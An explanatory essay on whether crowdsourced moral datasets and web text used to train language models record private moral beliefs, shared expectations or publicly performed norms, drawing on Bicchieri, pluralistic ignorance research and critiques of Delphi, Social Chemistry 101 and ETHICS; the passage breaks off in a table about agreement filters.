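# Do web text and crowdsourced moral datasets record performed norms or privately held ones?

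## Private belief, public expectation and public performance

A norm corpus is a dataset of situations paired with judgments or rules about how people should behave. AI researchers build these corpora to teach language models ordinary morality and to test how much of it the models have learned. The judgments come from strangers arguing about a quarrel on a web forum, or from paid workers who write down a rule or label an action right or wrong. It is unclear what these judgments are evidence of, because someone who writes "that was rude" may be stating a conviction, repeating what other people seem to think, or saying what readers will approve of.

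In an invented but typical post on the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole (AITA), a woman in an office of a hundred people declines to contribute to a present for a departing colleague she barely knew. A co-worker calls her cheap, and she asks the forum whether she was in the wrong. If someone replies that most people say she was, that could mean that most people privately think she should have paid, that most believe the others think so, whatever their own view, or that most would say so with the envelope going round and colleagues watching. Often all three are true, but when they differ, it matters which one a dataset contains.

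### The material

On AITA, users describe conflicts from their own lives and ask who was at fault. Commenters give a verdict of YTA if the poster is at fault or NTA if not, and other labels cover cases where everybody or nobody behaved badly. Readers vote comments up or down, and after a fixed period the forum attaches the top-voted comment's verdict to the post. Each post then pairs a situation in plain English with a label, which makes it nearly ready-made data for researchers.

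Paid crowdworkers wrote the rules of thumb in Social Chemistry 101, a 2020 dataset. They read a short situation and wrote sentences judging an action in it, such as "It's rude to run the blender at 5am". Some of the situations came from AITA, but the workers did not see the threads or the votes.

Each item in an ethics benchmark describes an action or a choice, and a model scores a point if it gives the answer that the benchmark's makers count as correct. That answer usually rests on agreement among several people who label the item, and the makers drop the item if the labels conflict too much.

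By far the largest body of material is text from the public web, which is not a norm corpus. Developers use it to train language models to predict each next piece of text from what came before. It includes advice columns, sermons, complaints about neighbours and forum threads. Nobody asked the writers a question, so there is no instruction wording to check, and most of them had readers in mind.

### What holds a social norm up

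The terms for these distinctions come largely from the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri. A personal normative belief is what a person privately thinks people ought to do, whatever others think. An empirical expectation is a belief about what others do. A normative expectation is a belief about what others think people ought to do. In *Game theoretic accounts of norms*, Bicchieri and Sontuoso describe empirical expectations as first-order beliefs, about behaviour, and normative expectations as second-order beliefs, about what other people believe.

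In *The Rules We Live By* (2006) Bicchieri uses the two expectations to define a social norm. Take a rule R, a type of situation S and a population P. R is a social norm in P if a large enough part of P meets the following conditions:

- Each of these people knows that R exists and that it applies in S.
- Each prefers to follow R in S, provided that she believes enough others follow it, and also believes that enough others expect her to follow it.

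Some people need a stronger version of the second proviso: they conform only if they believe that the others also want them to and may reward or punish them. People follow the norm, rather than merely having it, when enough of these conditional followers think their provisos hold. There is no fixed number that counts as enough, and each person has her own threshold.

The definition covers situations in which interests conflict but everyone could gain from cooperation. The office envelope fits well enough, because most people like working in a place where leavers get a present, and most would rather keep the money. The definition does not require personal normative beliefs, so people need not think R is a good rule.

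Bicchieri tests for a norm of this kind by asking whether a person would still want to comply if she came to believe that others did not, or that they did not expect it of her. Bicchieri brushes her teeth whatever other people do, so that is a habit. But she would not ask for a salary in proportion to her education if she expected her co-workers to go by seniority. On her account, moral rules need not depend on such expectations. An AITA verdict does not show which sort of rule is behind it, because "You should have chipped in" could come from a commenter who would chip in at any office or from one who would stop as soon as everyone else stopped.

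The word "ought" can also express either prudence or obligation. People ought to drive on the right, where that is the rule, because otherwise they may die, and they ought to cut a cake into equal parts because that is fair. Bicchieri treats the driving case as prudential advice and reserves "normative expectation" for obligations like the one about the cake. Rules of thumb do not separate the two, so "you shouldn't be the only one who doesn't pay" could be a warning or a judgment.

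On this view, behaviour is a poor guide to norms. Bicchieri cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's report on the Ik, a starving hunter-gatherer people who mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and create a debt. An observer would rarely have seen anyone follow or break a norm of reciprocity, yet that norm explained why they made their repairs at night.

A norm can therefore persist after people stop privately supporting it. Bicchieri gives the example of a community in which most women dislike wearing a veil and do not believe that anyone ought to wear one. Each sees the others veiled, infers that they do it from conviction, and concludes that they expect the same of her. So each complies, and the others take her compliance as further evidence of conviction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* describes a family of theories on which norms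 are clusters of self-fulfilling expectations, and the veil case shows that a norm may need little else to persist. Bicchieri also conjectures that norms governing private conduct may last longer than others because nobody can see how many people break them, and may collapse quickly once people find out.

### Pluralistic ignorance

The women in that example show pluralistic ignorance, in which many people misjudge what most others in their group privately think. The social psychologist Floyd Allport described the idea in 1924, and he and his student Daniel Katz introduced the term in a 1931 book. Miller (2023) recounts one of Katz's findings in *A century of pluralistic ignorance*. Most white fraternity members in Katz's student survey said they had no personal objection to admitting racial minorities, but most voted to keep them out. Those in favour of admission believed they were outnumbered.

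Miller points out that only a group can be pluralistically ignorant, because the term refers to the difference between what members think on average and what they suppose, on average, the group thinks. Pluralistic ignorance is therefore compatible with the false consensus effect, the tendency to assume that others resemble oneself. For example, people who condemn an act and people who accept it may both greatly overestimate how many of their peers condemn it, with those who condemn it giving the higher estimate.

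The best-known modern case is four studies of Princeton undergraduates and alcohol, which Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller published in 1993. In *HumanStudy-Bench*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) summarise the designs and rebuild three of the studies as a test for simulated participants. In Study 1, 132 students rated on an 11-point scale how comfortable they were with drinking on campus, then how comfortable the average student was, and marked the range they thought covered half of all students. Study 2, with 242 students, added a rating for friends and varied whether students rated themselves or other people first. Study 4 asked 94 students about the university's ban on beer kegs and how far they thought their own view differed from others'. Study 3, which was not rebuilt, followed students over a semester.

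Students rated themselves as less comfortable than both the average student and their own friends. If the sample is representative, students cannot on average be less comfortable than the average student, because the average of their own ratings is the average student's comfort. They also overestimated how alike their fellow students were. Over the semester, the men's private attitudes shifted towards the average they had wrongly imagined, but the women's did not.

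*Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students* (Schroeder and Prentice, 1998) describes an earlier survey by Perkins and Berkowitz in which students chose one of five statements to represent their own feelings about drinking and one to represent the general attitude on campus. Almost two thirds chose a moderate statement for themselves. Under 20% chose either of the two more permissive statements for themselves, but over 60% chose one of those two for the campus.

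These figures may not measure private morality. A student can feel uncomfortable with heavy drinking without thinking it wrong. Students might also have lowered their own comfort rating, but not the average student's, to look sensible to a psychologist, which would produce the same gap. This is social desirability bias, the tendency to give researchers or employers the answer that makes one look good, and comparing ratings cannot rule it out.

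In September, Schroeder and Prentice assigned 452 first-year students at Princeton to one of two types of discussion. One presented data on how students misjudge each other's comfort with drinking, and the other covered making responsible decisions as an individual. Four to six months later, a subsample reported on their drinking, and those from the discussions about misjudgment reported drinking significantly less. If the original gap between students' own reported comfort and the comfort they attributed to others had come only from socially acceptable answers, learning about it should have had little effect. However, the drinking figures were also self-reported, and the study compares two treatments because the university would not accept a group without any discussion. Other measures suggest that the discussions about misjudgment weakened the norm's influence, which would fit Bicchieri's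 account that people follow a norm because of expectations rather than private attitudes.

Miller distinguishes two ways that groups get into this state. In one, people see only a few unrepresentative members of a large group. In the other, everyone can see everyone, as in a lecture hall. Confused students keep their hands down for fear of looking stupid, but when they see that no one else's hand is up, they assume the others have understood rather than that they are also hiding their confusion.

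### Saying what one does not think

Pluralistic ignorance is a mistake about what other people think, and it doesn't determine what anyone says aloud. In 1987 the economist Timur Kuran coined the term preference falsification for stating in public a preference that differs from one's private one because of social pressure. His book *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) treats it as a trade-off between the discomfort of misrepresenting oneself and the reputation one stands to gain or lose. The discomfort, felt as resentment or humiliation, grows with the distance between what people say and what they want. The effect on reputation depends on how many others publicly take each side, since those others hand out the rewards and penalties. Each person who gives way therefore makes it harder for the next to hold out. Kuran calls the distribution of people's real preferences "private opinion" and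 the distribution of their stated preferences "public opinion", and he regards the secret ballot as a partial cure for the difference between them.

Kuran distinguishes preference falsification from self-censorship, which is only keeping quiet. He argues that people who fake a preference also have to defend it. To pass as a believer in trade quotas, for example, a person has to produce facts and arguments in favour of them. If he is right, an insincere verdict on AITA would come with suitable reasons, and a model trained on the thread would learn those reasons along with the verdict. Kuran thinks the effect compounds over generations, because the young hear only what their elders felt safe to say, and some come to sincerely hold views that their parents faked.

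Public speech can also differ from private belief without anyone lying. Miller draws on the sociologist Erving Goffman, who held that people tend to display their society's official values more faithfully before an audience than in the rest of their conduct. Someone who speaks as a teacher or a student may be expressing that role honestly. In a 1972 study that Miller describes, only a few schoolteachers supported strict control over pupils, yet most believed that most of their colleagues did. The researchers attributed this to how teachers behave when others are looking. The wider term "performed norm" covers such cases and means a norm as people state or enforce it before an audience, whether or not they hold it privately.

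Pluralistic ignorance and preference falsification often occur together, but either can occur without the other. People may know that nobody believes the official line and still repeat it. A few vocal members may also give a group a false picture of its own views, even when everyone who speaks is sincere.

### One hundred people and an envelope

In the invented office of 100 people, 30 privately think it wrong not to chip in. When a researcher asks everyone to guess how many of the 100 think so, the average guess is 70. When the matter comes up at a staff meeting and each person has to say something, 60 say that not chipping in is wrong.

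| Question put to the 100 | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you yourself think it is wrong?", by secret ballot | Personal normative belief | 30 say yes |
| "How many of the 100 think it is wrong?" | Normative expectation | Average guess of 70 |
| "Do most people here think it is wrong?" | Normative expectation, as a yes or no | Between 40 and 100 say yes |
| "Is it wrong?", by show of hands at the meeting | Performed norm | 60 say yes |
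| "How many of the 100 chip in?" | Empirical expectation | Not fixed by the example |
| "Is it wrong?", on a form with no further instruction | Depends on how each person takes the question | Could match any of the counts above |

The first two rows are enough to detect pluralistic ignorance. Reed College's *Pluralistic Ignorance*, a website for a social psychology course that surveys its own campus, describes the usual procedure, which is to average individual attitudes to get the actual norm, average the guesses to get the perceived norm, and compare the two. Here they differ by 40 points. The count from the meeting also shows that at least 30 people said something they do not think, even if all 30 who privately condemn the act also condemned it aloud.

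A forum that keeps only the winning verdict would magnify this difference between secret and public votes. The woman with the closed purse wins 70 to 30 by secret ballot, so the label is NTA, but she loses 60 to 40 at the meeting, so the label is YTA. The stored label doesn't show how close the vote was or under what conditions people voted.

The yes-or-no question in the third row has a wide range because different sets of guesses can average 70. If 60 people guess 50 and the other 40 guess 100, only those 40 believe that a majority condemns her. If everyone guesses 70, all 100 believe it. In that case, any handful of labellers from the office would all say that most people think it wrong, and a benchmark that filters for agreement would keep the item as a clear one. If the labellers had given their private views instead, three picked at random would have agreed only a little over a third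 of the time, and the benchmark might well have discarded the item. Agreement between labellers is therefore weak evidence that they share a view, unless one knows which question they thought they were answering, which depends largely on the wording of the annotation task.

Web text raises a further problem because nobody has to speak. Suppose the 40 people who would not condemn her at the meeting avoid the subject online, which is self-censorship in Kuran's sense. The office then produces 60 written condemnations and no defence, from a group in which 30 people object.

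None of this shows that any real corpus contains such a gap. *The Illusion of Disapproval*, a study of attitudes to tattooed teachers, argues that a claim of pluralistic ignorance requires a direct comparison between what people privately believe and what they think the relevant group believes. A dataset with one label per situation records only one side of that comparison, and it is often unclear which side.

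Coggins and Steinert (2023), in *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots*, apply the same worry to machines that learn norms from people. In their hypothetical case, 80% of a community tell a robot's designers that they favour a norm, but many say so only because they think everyone else favours it. The designers then build a robot that upholds a norm many of these people dislike, and its behaviour becomes further false evidence that the norm is popular. Coggins and Steinert extend the argument to robots that learn by watching, because people also act on norms they privately dislike. They present no measurements, so how often this happens remains open.

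Their objection is also weaker when the machine's job is to avoid giving offence. A new employee who wants to know whether colleagues will mind about the envelope needs the 60, or perhaps the 70, and the secret ballot would mislead her. The woman who wrote the post, however, wanted to know whether she had done anything wrong, and she would mostly learn from the 70 how badly her colleagues misjudge one another.

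## Four readings of what the moral datasets record

Researchers who build, use or criticise norm corpora disagree about what the labels are evidence of. Some think the labels record shared expectations, as the datasets' makers intended. Others suspect they record a performance, and a third group trusts them as sincere judgments. A fourth group thinks the labels mix so many things that none of these descriptions fits a whole dataset. Few of these researchers argue the point at length, so the case for each view has to take premises from related research on manners, outrage and anonymity.

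### Shared expectations

Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) present *Social Chemistry 101* as a description of norms, not a prescription. They call a rule of thumb a "descriptive cultural norm" and write that such rules "describe social expectations". In one of their examples, someone punches a friend for stealing from him, and four rules come to mind: it is unacceptable to injure people, people should not steal, it is bad to betray a friend, and it is OK to want revenge. These rules do not produce an overall verdict, and Forbes and colleagues do not need one, because they want to record the unspoken standards that people bring to the situation. They limit the claim to English-speaking cultures in North America.

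Whatever the datasets aimed to record, workers could still have written down their own opinions. The best argument that people answer such questions by reporting a common standard comes from a study of manners. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, used ratings from 555 Americans, who scored behaviours in particular places, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church, from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). Language models estimated the average rating, and their estimates were closer to it than nearly all the individual raters' scores were.

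That comparison is fair only if the raters and the models were doing the same task. The tasks appear to differ, because the models had to guess a group average and each person just gave a rating. Strimling and colleagues answer that someone who calls a behaviour inappropriate is mostly reporting a norm she thinks her group shares, rather than stating a preference. On this view, each rating is one person's estimate of the common standard. In support, they cite research in which people making social judgments try to infer others' attitudes.

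Put as premises, the case runs:

1. The makers of a norm corpus want to describe a community's norms, not to settle what is right.
2. Those norms consist largely of what members of the community expect of one another.
3. A person who calls an action rude, inappropriate or unacceptable is mainly reporting the standard she believes her community shares.
4. Most people know their community's standards fairly well, and individual errors cancel out when many people answer.
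5. A corpus of such answers therefore records normative expectations, which is what its makers wanted.

The argument depends on premise 3, which also determines how to interpret disagreement between raters. American raters gave kissing at the cinema an average of 4.57. If they were estimating a standard, kissing there is borderline, and anyone who gave it a 1 or an 8 misjudged American manners. If they were giving their own opinions, the same average could come from a country divided between people who mind and people who do not, and no rater made a mistake.

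Strimling and colleagues are not entirely settled on this. In discussing the study's limitations, they describe the human raters as making subjective judgments, and they suggest that future studies ask people to predict the average too. The research on pluralistic ignorance they cite also counts partly against them. The Princeton students rated their own comfort with drinking differently from the average student's, which would make no sense if rating oneself were already a way of estimating the group. A defender could reply that comfort is a personal feeling, whereas "appropriate" refers to a public standard. In that case the argument is plausible for "rude" and "inappropriate", but less so for "wrong" or for the question of whether someone is "the asshole".

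Premise 4 is weaker than it looks, because errors cancel only if they point in different directions, and in pluralistic ignorance most people err in the same direction. People who hold this view can accept this, because in the invented office a corpus that matched the average guess would still capture expectations exactly, even though it would be badly wrong about private belief.

### Performance before an audience

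Research on moral talk online gives more reason for suspicion. In *Morality in the anthropocene*, Robertson, Shariff and Van Bavel (2024) start from evidence that people are more likely to punish a wrongdoer when they have an audience. In a small group, punishing a cheat is risky, so doing it shows commitment to the group and raises the punisher's standing. Online, the wrongdoer is usually a distant stranger, and condemning them takes almost no effort or risk but still earns likes. Robertson and colleagues conclude that online condemnation is a poor signal of commitment and an easy route to virtue signalling, by which they mean publicly claiming to be virtuous for the sake of one's reputation without living up to the claim.

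A separate problem is that a small minority of users write most of the political content online. Robertson and colleagues cite a finding that 10% of users write 97% of the political posts on Twitter/X. The University of Bath's *The (not so) funhouse mirror factory* (2026) puts the top tenth's share of political content online at over 90%. The most active users also tend to hold the most extreme views, and algorithms that reward engagement spread their posts.

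Robertson, del Rosario and Van Bavel compared social media to a funhouse mirror in 2024. Yang, Young and Vela summarize the idea in *How a small but vocal minority of social media users distort reality*, a report for the American broadcaster PBS: a few extreme and vocal users distort social media's reflection of society.

Anyone who mistakes that image for general opinion will misjudge what other people expect. Kozyreva, Lewandowsky and Hertwig (2020), in *Citizens Versus the Internet*, point out that people offline learn what others think from a limited number of contacts, most of whom live nearby. Online, members of a small, scattered minority can find one another and look like a large community, so even extreme opinions can seem common.

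People may then adjust what they say. *Social Sampling and Expressed Attitudes* models this with simulated people whose private attitudes may differ from the ones they express. In one run, about 70% of them privately leaned to one side of a question. Each estimated the general view by counting how many of eight neighbours expressed support for the opposite side. The run illustrates how pluralistic ignorance can arise when people judge opinion only by what those around them say.

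From this research one can build the following case:

1. People condemn more readily before an audience, because condemning wrongdoers can improve their reputation.
2. Condemning a stranger online costs almost nothing, so people may condemn acts that they do not privately mind much.
3. A small and unusually extreme minority writes most of what appears, and ranking by engagement puts it in front of everyone else.
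4. Readers mistake what they see for general opinion, which distorts what they think others expect and then what they are willing to say.
5. Norm corpora and training text draw on such platforms, so they can misreport both private beliefs and the expectations that people meet in ordinary life.

These effects matter for the datasets only if the verdicts would be different if nobody were watching, or if the silent readers answered too. Most of the evidence concerns politics, where people can signal support for a side, and they may not behave the same way when judging a quarrel about a leaving present. Robertson and colleagues say that people can signal moral beliefs they really hold, and that their wider account still needs testing.

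Robertson and colleagues also discuss a challenge from Bor and Petersen, who found that people are about as hostile online as they are offline. If so, the internet mainly makes hostile people easier to see. Robertson and colleagues reply that greater visibility is enough to make the online world more hostile. That may be right, but it explains the hostility by whose comments get seen rather than by commenters' motives, so Premise 3 could be true even if every commenter were sincere.

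Paid workers have no public to impress, and no algorithm ranks their answers, but their employer can reject their work. Coggins and Steinert criticize any method that relies on people to convey their norms honestly, which would include annotation tasks, but the research on outrage doesn't support their argument in that case.

### Sincere judgment

Psychologists who study morality in the laboratory typically use hypothetical scenarios, often extreme ones involving murder or incest, that are nothing like most people's moral problems. Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues (2025), in *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas*, turned to AITA for common, mild and uncertain cases involving friends, family and co-workers. They regard "AITA?" as a colloquial way of asking whether one has committed a moral infraction. The commenters' verdicts show how other people evaluate the same conflict.

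Yudkin and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit's users are younger than the general population. They also acknowledge that asking who is "the asshole" may invite judgments of character rather than of actions, and leave out very grave or clearly wrong matters. None of these limitations implies that commenters say things they do not think.

To get from "these are moral judgments" to "these are what people privately believe", one needs a further step, and the usual candidate is the pseudonym. A commenter with a made-up name has little reputation at stake, so in Kuran's trade-off honesty should usually win. The full case is then:

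1. People come to AITA because they are unsure whether they did wrong and want to know.
2. Commenters understand this as a moral question, and answer it with a verdict and their reasons.
3. Pseudonyms free commenters from most of the pressure that makes people misstate their views.
4. Across millions of comments, jokes and grudges make little difference to the general pattern.
5. The verdicts are therefore close enough to what commenters privately think to serve as evidence about everyday morality.

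Premise 3 most needs checking, because Kozyreva and colleagues describe mixed evidence on whether people reveal more about themselves online. In one systematic review, people disclosed more online than face to face in four of the six experiments, but in six of the nine surveys, respondents said they disclosed more, or would be more willing to, with their offline friends. People also seem more willing to give sensitive information in online surveys, where the researcher is less present. That would also strengthen the case for paid annotators, since most of them work online.

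These studies are about disclosure, which mostly means telling others about oneself, so they fit the AITA poster who admits to something embarrassing better than the commenter who judges a stranger. Lower inhibition also does not make people more accurate about their own views. Kozyreva and colleagues note that it can lead to generosity or abuse online. A person who feels free to insult a stranger may condemn him more harshly than she would on reflection. Pseudonymous commenters also still have an audience. Readers vote on each comment, and a regular user may care about her account's standing even if nobody can trace it to her.

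### A mixture

Much of the criticism of norm corpora grew out of a dispute about Delphi, an AI system that outputs a moral judgment of a briefly described action. It rates "helping a friend" as good and "helping a friend spread fake news" as bad. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained it on 1.7 million judgments from several crowdsourced datasets (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021).

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, object that many of these are not moral judgments. Delphi's output for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy is "It's bad", which is medical advice. Its output for a Mormon who drinks coffee is "you shouldn't", which presumably reflects a religious rule. The word "should" is also ambiguous. "Should I do my homework?" can be a question about what one wants, what would serve one's goals or what the rules require, and Talat and colleagues count only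 the last as an ethical question. Short descriptions leave out the setting too, and Talat and colleagues cite an experiment in which people resolved the same moral dilemmas differently in virtual reality than on paper.

The labels in Social Chemistry 101 give some support to this view. Forbes and colleagues had workers label separately how good or bad an action is, how many people would probably agree, and how much cultural pressure people feel to do it or avoid it. These labels are often correlated but can differ. Some actions are judged good or bad without any pressure attached, while people feel strong pressure about others that are morally neutral. If one worker can give three different answers about the same action, a dataset with a single label could contain any of them.

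Critics of this kind could argue as follows:

1. Words such as "bad" and "should" cover morality, manners, health, religion and prudence, and a one-line description often does not settle which applies.
2. Labellers settle it in different ways, and a pooled dataset combines answers to different questions.
3. A single label does not show which question its author had in mind.
4. The data therefore show how certain people labelled certain items, and the average need not match anyone's private belief or anyone's expectation.

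This objection matters only if labellers interpret the question differently often enough to change the labels. Talat and colleagues give examples but no count, so the share of mixed or misplaced items remains unknown. Some of the mixing can also be avoided. Forbes and colleagues had workers mark whether each rule was a matter of morality, a social norm or general advice such as "It is good to eat when you are hungry". The soy milk case requires this sort of distinction.

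LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. Their main case is the Moral Machine, an online game in which players decide who should be spared when a self-driving car cannot avoid an accident. A developer could score an AI system by how closely its choices match the players' choices. LaCroix and Luccioni argue that this score would measure "a sociological fact" about how a set of people annotates a set of problems, on average, rather than whether the system's choices are ethical, because what people say they would do does not settle what anyone ought to do. They make a related complaint about Lourie and colleagues' dataset of ethical dilemmas, because philosophers design moral dilemmas to have no right answer.

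LaCroix and Luccioni also argue that an ethics benchmark needs moral facts to check answers against, and that philosophers dispute whether there are any. Some philosophers hold that moral claims express attitudes and are neither true nor false, and others hold that all moral claims are false. This argument may be too broad, because another position they list treats morality as a function of social conventions, and on that position an accurate record of conventions might be just what a benchmark needs. It would then matter a great deal whether the labels record conventions or a performance of them.

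Talat and colleagues have a second objection, which would apply even to perfectly clean data. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton reported that the average of many guesses at the weight of an ox was very close to the truth. Averaging worked because the ox had an actual weight for people to estimate. Talat and colleagues think it a category error to treat morality in the same way, since the average moral judgment often reflects the majority's view and majorities can be wrong. For example, prejudice against Roma people is a majority view in parts of Europe, and a model trained on judgments made there could reproduce it. They also argue that Delphi is prescriptive, whatever its makers call it, because a survey can report that people disagree, but a system that outputs "it's wrong" gives one side's answer.

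### The reply from Delphi's makers

In their revised paper, Jiang and colleagues, including the philosopher Regina Rini, present Delphi as a model that predicts people's judgments. They place it in a larger scheme from the philosopher John Rawls. By their account, Rawls proposed in 1951 to look for patterns in the moral opinions of many people, and in 1971 added constraints from a theory of justice. Under this scheme, common sense sometimes corrects the theory, and the theory sometimes overrules a widespread belief. Crowdsourced judgments supply only the opinions, so nobody has to treat the average as correct. A description of those opinions would include a majority's prejudice against Roma people, which the requirements of justice would then overrule.

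This answers the complaint about averaging better than the one about mixture. Rawls's 1951 procedure used the considered judgments of competent people who had nothing to gain or lose by them. Part of the dispute is whether forum verdicts and paid annotations come close to meeting those conditions.

Jiang and colleagues also argue on practical grounds that AI systems already make decisions with moral weight, such as screening job applicants, and that ordinary training on web text had not taught them enough about morality. On judgments it had not seen in training, Delphi matched the crowd's judgment 92.8% of the time, against 60.2% for GPT-3, a leading language model of the period. A model could also score highly on this measure by predicting the judgments of a population with appalling morals. Jiang and colleagues admit that Delphi is inconsistent and has pervasive biases.

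Talat and colleagues would prefer engineers to make technology safe without asking it for moral judgments, as they did with seat belts. They note that Delphi's public demonstration warned people not to use its outputs as advice for humans. Such a warning may not achieve much. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, the journal version, that millions of people already rely on AI systems such as chatbots to help them make decisions. These people are likely to take a prediction of what others would say as advice about what to do.

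### Where the readings part

Some of these views can be true of the same comment. Someone who writes YTA may sincerely mean that people here do not behave like that, so her verdict also reports what others expect. The two views imply different verdicts from a person who privately rejects a norm she knows others hold. She writes NTA if commenters give their own convictions and YTA if they report the common standard.

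Performance and expectations also overlap, because a commenter who plays to an audience needs some idea of what it wants. Her verdict is then evidence of what she thinks the forum's readers expect. Those readers may have little in common with her family, so it could be a fair record of the forum's norms but a poor one of her family's.

Suppose all 100 people in the invented office comment under pseudonyms on the post about the leaving present. As before, 30 privately think the woman was wrong, the average guess is 70, and 60 would condemn her in front of colleagues. The table shows how many would call her wrong on each view, and what would happen if the forum changed the question or hid the answers.

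| What the labels record | "Was she wrong?", answers visible | "Do you yourself think so, whatever others think?", answers visible | "Was she wrong?", answers secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared expectations | 40 to 100, depending on how the guesses are spread | 30 | 40 to 100 |
| Performance | 60 | About 60 | 30 |
| Sincere judgment | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| A mixture | Could be any of these | Closer to 30 | Closer to 30 |

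Changing the wording therefore tests for expectations, and hiding the answers tests for performance, so a study that does only one could miss the other effect.

The table assumes that everyone comments, which hardly ever happens. If the 30 who disapprove write YTA and the other 70 scroll past, the thread is unanimous and every comment in it is sincere. The comments would then reflect what the commenters really think, as defenders of AITA claim, but the thread would still misrepresent the whole group, as the funhouse-mirror researchers claim. Better wording or secret answers would not help, because neither would add the views of the 70 who didn't comment.

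The mixture view is the hardest to refute, since almost any result fits some blend of motives and interpretations. Its supporters would have to say roughly how much of each a given dataset contains before the view could predict anything. The mixture view contradicts the other views only where they claim to cover everything. Rules of thumb could mostly record expectations while AITA verdicts mostly record convictions, and a model trained on both would receive them in the same format.

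## What the annotators were asked

The makers of the main crowdsourced corpora have published or described their instructions, and these seldom ask workers what they themselves think.

### Rules for a five-year-old

Social Chemistry 101 began with 104,000 one-sentence situations. Forbes and colleagues took 32,000 of them from titles on r/confessions, a Reddit forum for personal admissions, and 30,000 from AITA titles. Another 30,000 were sentences from ROCStories, a collection of very short everyday stories, and 12,000 were headlines from the American advice column Dear Abby.

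Each worker saw only the title of an AITA post with the words "AITA for" removed, such as "not wanting to do household chores". The worker did not see the votes or the body of the post, which contained most of the facts behind them. If AITA's voters were performing for one another, that could affect these rules only through the choice and phrasing of the titles.

Workers wrote one to five rules of thumb for each situation, about 292,000 in all. Their instructions were to "describe cultural expectations", as if to a five-year-old who doesn't yet know how the world works. Each rule had to judge an action, make sense on its own, and apply to other situations. In an example from the guidelines, about someone who had not tipped a cashier last Tuesday, "It's rude to be cheap" is unacceptable and "It's usually OK not to tip cashiers in retail or grocery stores" is acceptable.

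The phrase "cultural expectations" refers to normative expectations, which supports the makers' own account of the data. But the task also involved an imaginary child, and adults often teach children a stricter and simpler morality than the one they live by. A parent who invents excuses to avoid dinner parties, for example, will still tell a five-year-old that lying is wrong. Workers who took the instruction literally may have written down the norms that adults perform in front of children. Forbes and colleagues did not try a version of the task without the child, so it is unclear how much difference the child made.

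### The labels on each rule

In a second stage, a worker, usually not the one who had written the rule, split each rule into an action and a judgment and answered a series of questions about them. The table shows four of the questions, applied to an invented rule, "It's rude not to chip in for a colleague's leaving present". The worker in this example privately thinks it's fine not to chip in, but believes most people would disagree.

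| Label | Question | Whose view it asks for | Her answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social judgment | Which option best matches the rule's original judgment of the action? | The rule's author | Bad (−1) |
| Anticipated agreement | What portion of people probably agree? | Other people, as the worker guesses it | About 75–90% (3) |
| Cultural pressure | How much cultural pressure do you, or those you know, feel about the action? | The worker and her acquaintances, about pressure | Pressure against |
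| Legality | Where you live, how legal is the action? | The law, as the worker understands it | Legal |

None of these answers includes her own opinion of the rule. Forbes and colleagues say that workers can mark their disagreement through the agreement label, but that question is about other people. A worker who rejects a rule and knows that nearly everyone else accepts it should answer "over 90%". Workers are supposed to answer the pressure question based on their own feelings, but someone can feel pressure without agreeing with it. The woman who kept her purse closed might feel more pressure than her colleagues because she disagrees.

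Forbes and colleagues compute a score by multiplying the social judgment, from −2 (very bad) to 2 (very good), by the anticipated agreement, from 0 (almost no one) to 4 (nearly everyone). Scores run from −8 to 8, and the rule about the present gets −1 × 3 = −3. They use the score only to draw a graph and warn against basing quantitative claims on it. The warning is justified because the score does not distinguish a serious dispute from a minor matter on which nearly everyone agrees. A rule that abortion is very bad would score −2 × 2 = −4 if a worker thought that half of people agreed with it, and a rule that littering is bad would score −1 × 4 = −4 if the worker thought that nearly everyone agreed.

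The paper's main text describes the social judgment label as capturing "subjective moral judgment", but the appendix explains that workers transcribe the rule's verdict instead of choosing their own. Someone who reads only the main text could easily mistake the label for the workers' opinions. Judging by the questions, Social Chemistry 101 mostly records what people think is expected.

### "Clearly wrong"

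In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020), Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced ETHICS, a benchmark of more than 130,000 examples in five parts. One part covers commonsense morality, which they define as the moral standards that most people intuitively accept. That part contains about 10,000 short scenarios written by paid workers and 11,000 longer ones from AITA.

For the short scenarios, workers wrote one in which the narrator does something clearly wrong, then a similar one in which the narrator does not. A model has to predict whether the narrator clearly should not have acted that way. The task does not specify whose standards count. A worker could consult her own conscience, but the word "clearly" also gives her a reason to consider what other people think, since an act that only she condemns is not a clear case.

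In another part of ETHICS, workers who ranked situations by how pleasant they were had to take the perspective of a typical person from the US. When Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-3 on the dataset's questions about justice and duty, their prompt asked whether "most people" would find a statement reasonable. Their description of the commonsense task includes no such instruction, so the labels could reflect either workers' private views or their guesses about what others think.

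Five other workers then labelled each short scenario, and Hendrycks and colleagues kept it if at least four of the five agreed. The researchers had already avoided asking for scenarios on divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment.

The longer scenarios do use Reddit's votes. Hendrycks and colleagues took every comment that gave a clear verdict and added its upvotes to the total for that verdict. They kept a post if it had at least 100 votes and at least 95% of them favoured one side, and they removed highly political or sexual posts. The researchers gave these voters no instructions. Readers upvoted comments they liked, perhaps because they were funny or well argued, and one reader could upvote several comments.

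Hendrycks and colleagues also set aside about 1,000 disputed posts, with 40% to 60% of the votes on each side. Posts with intermediate agreement, such as 80%, went into neither this set nor the set of clear cases. The uncertainty of three language models was a poor guide to whether a post was disputed or clear, scoring 56% to 69% on a measure where guessing scores 50%.

### What the filters remove

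How much disagreement such filters remove depends on the agreement threshold and the number of labellers. Suppose labellers are drawn at random from a population and each gives a private view without knowing the others' answers. If a share *p* of the population thinks the act wrong, a filter that requires at least four of five labellers to agree will keep the scenario with probability *p*⁵ + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*), plus the same expression with *p* and 1 − *p* exchanged.

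| Private views in the population | At least 4 of 5 agree | At least 95 of 100 agree |
|---|---|---|
| 50% against 50% | 38% | Practically never |
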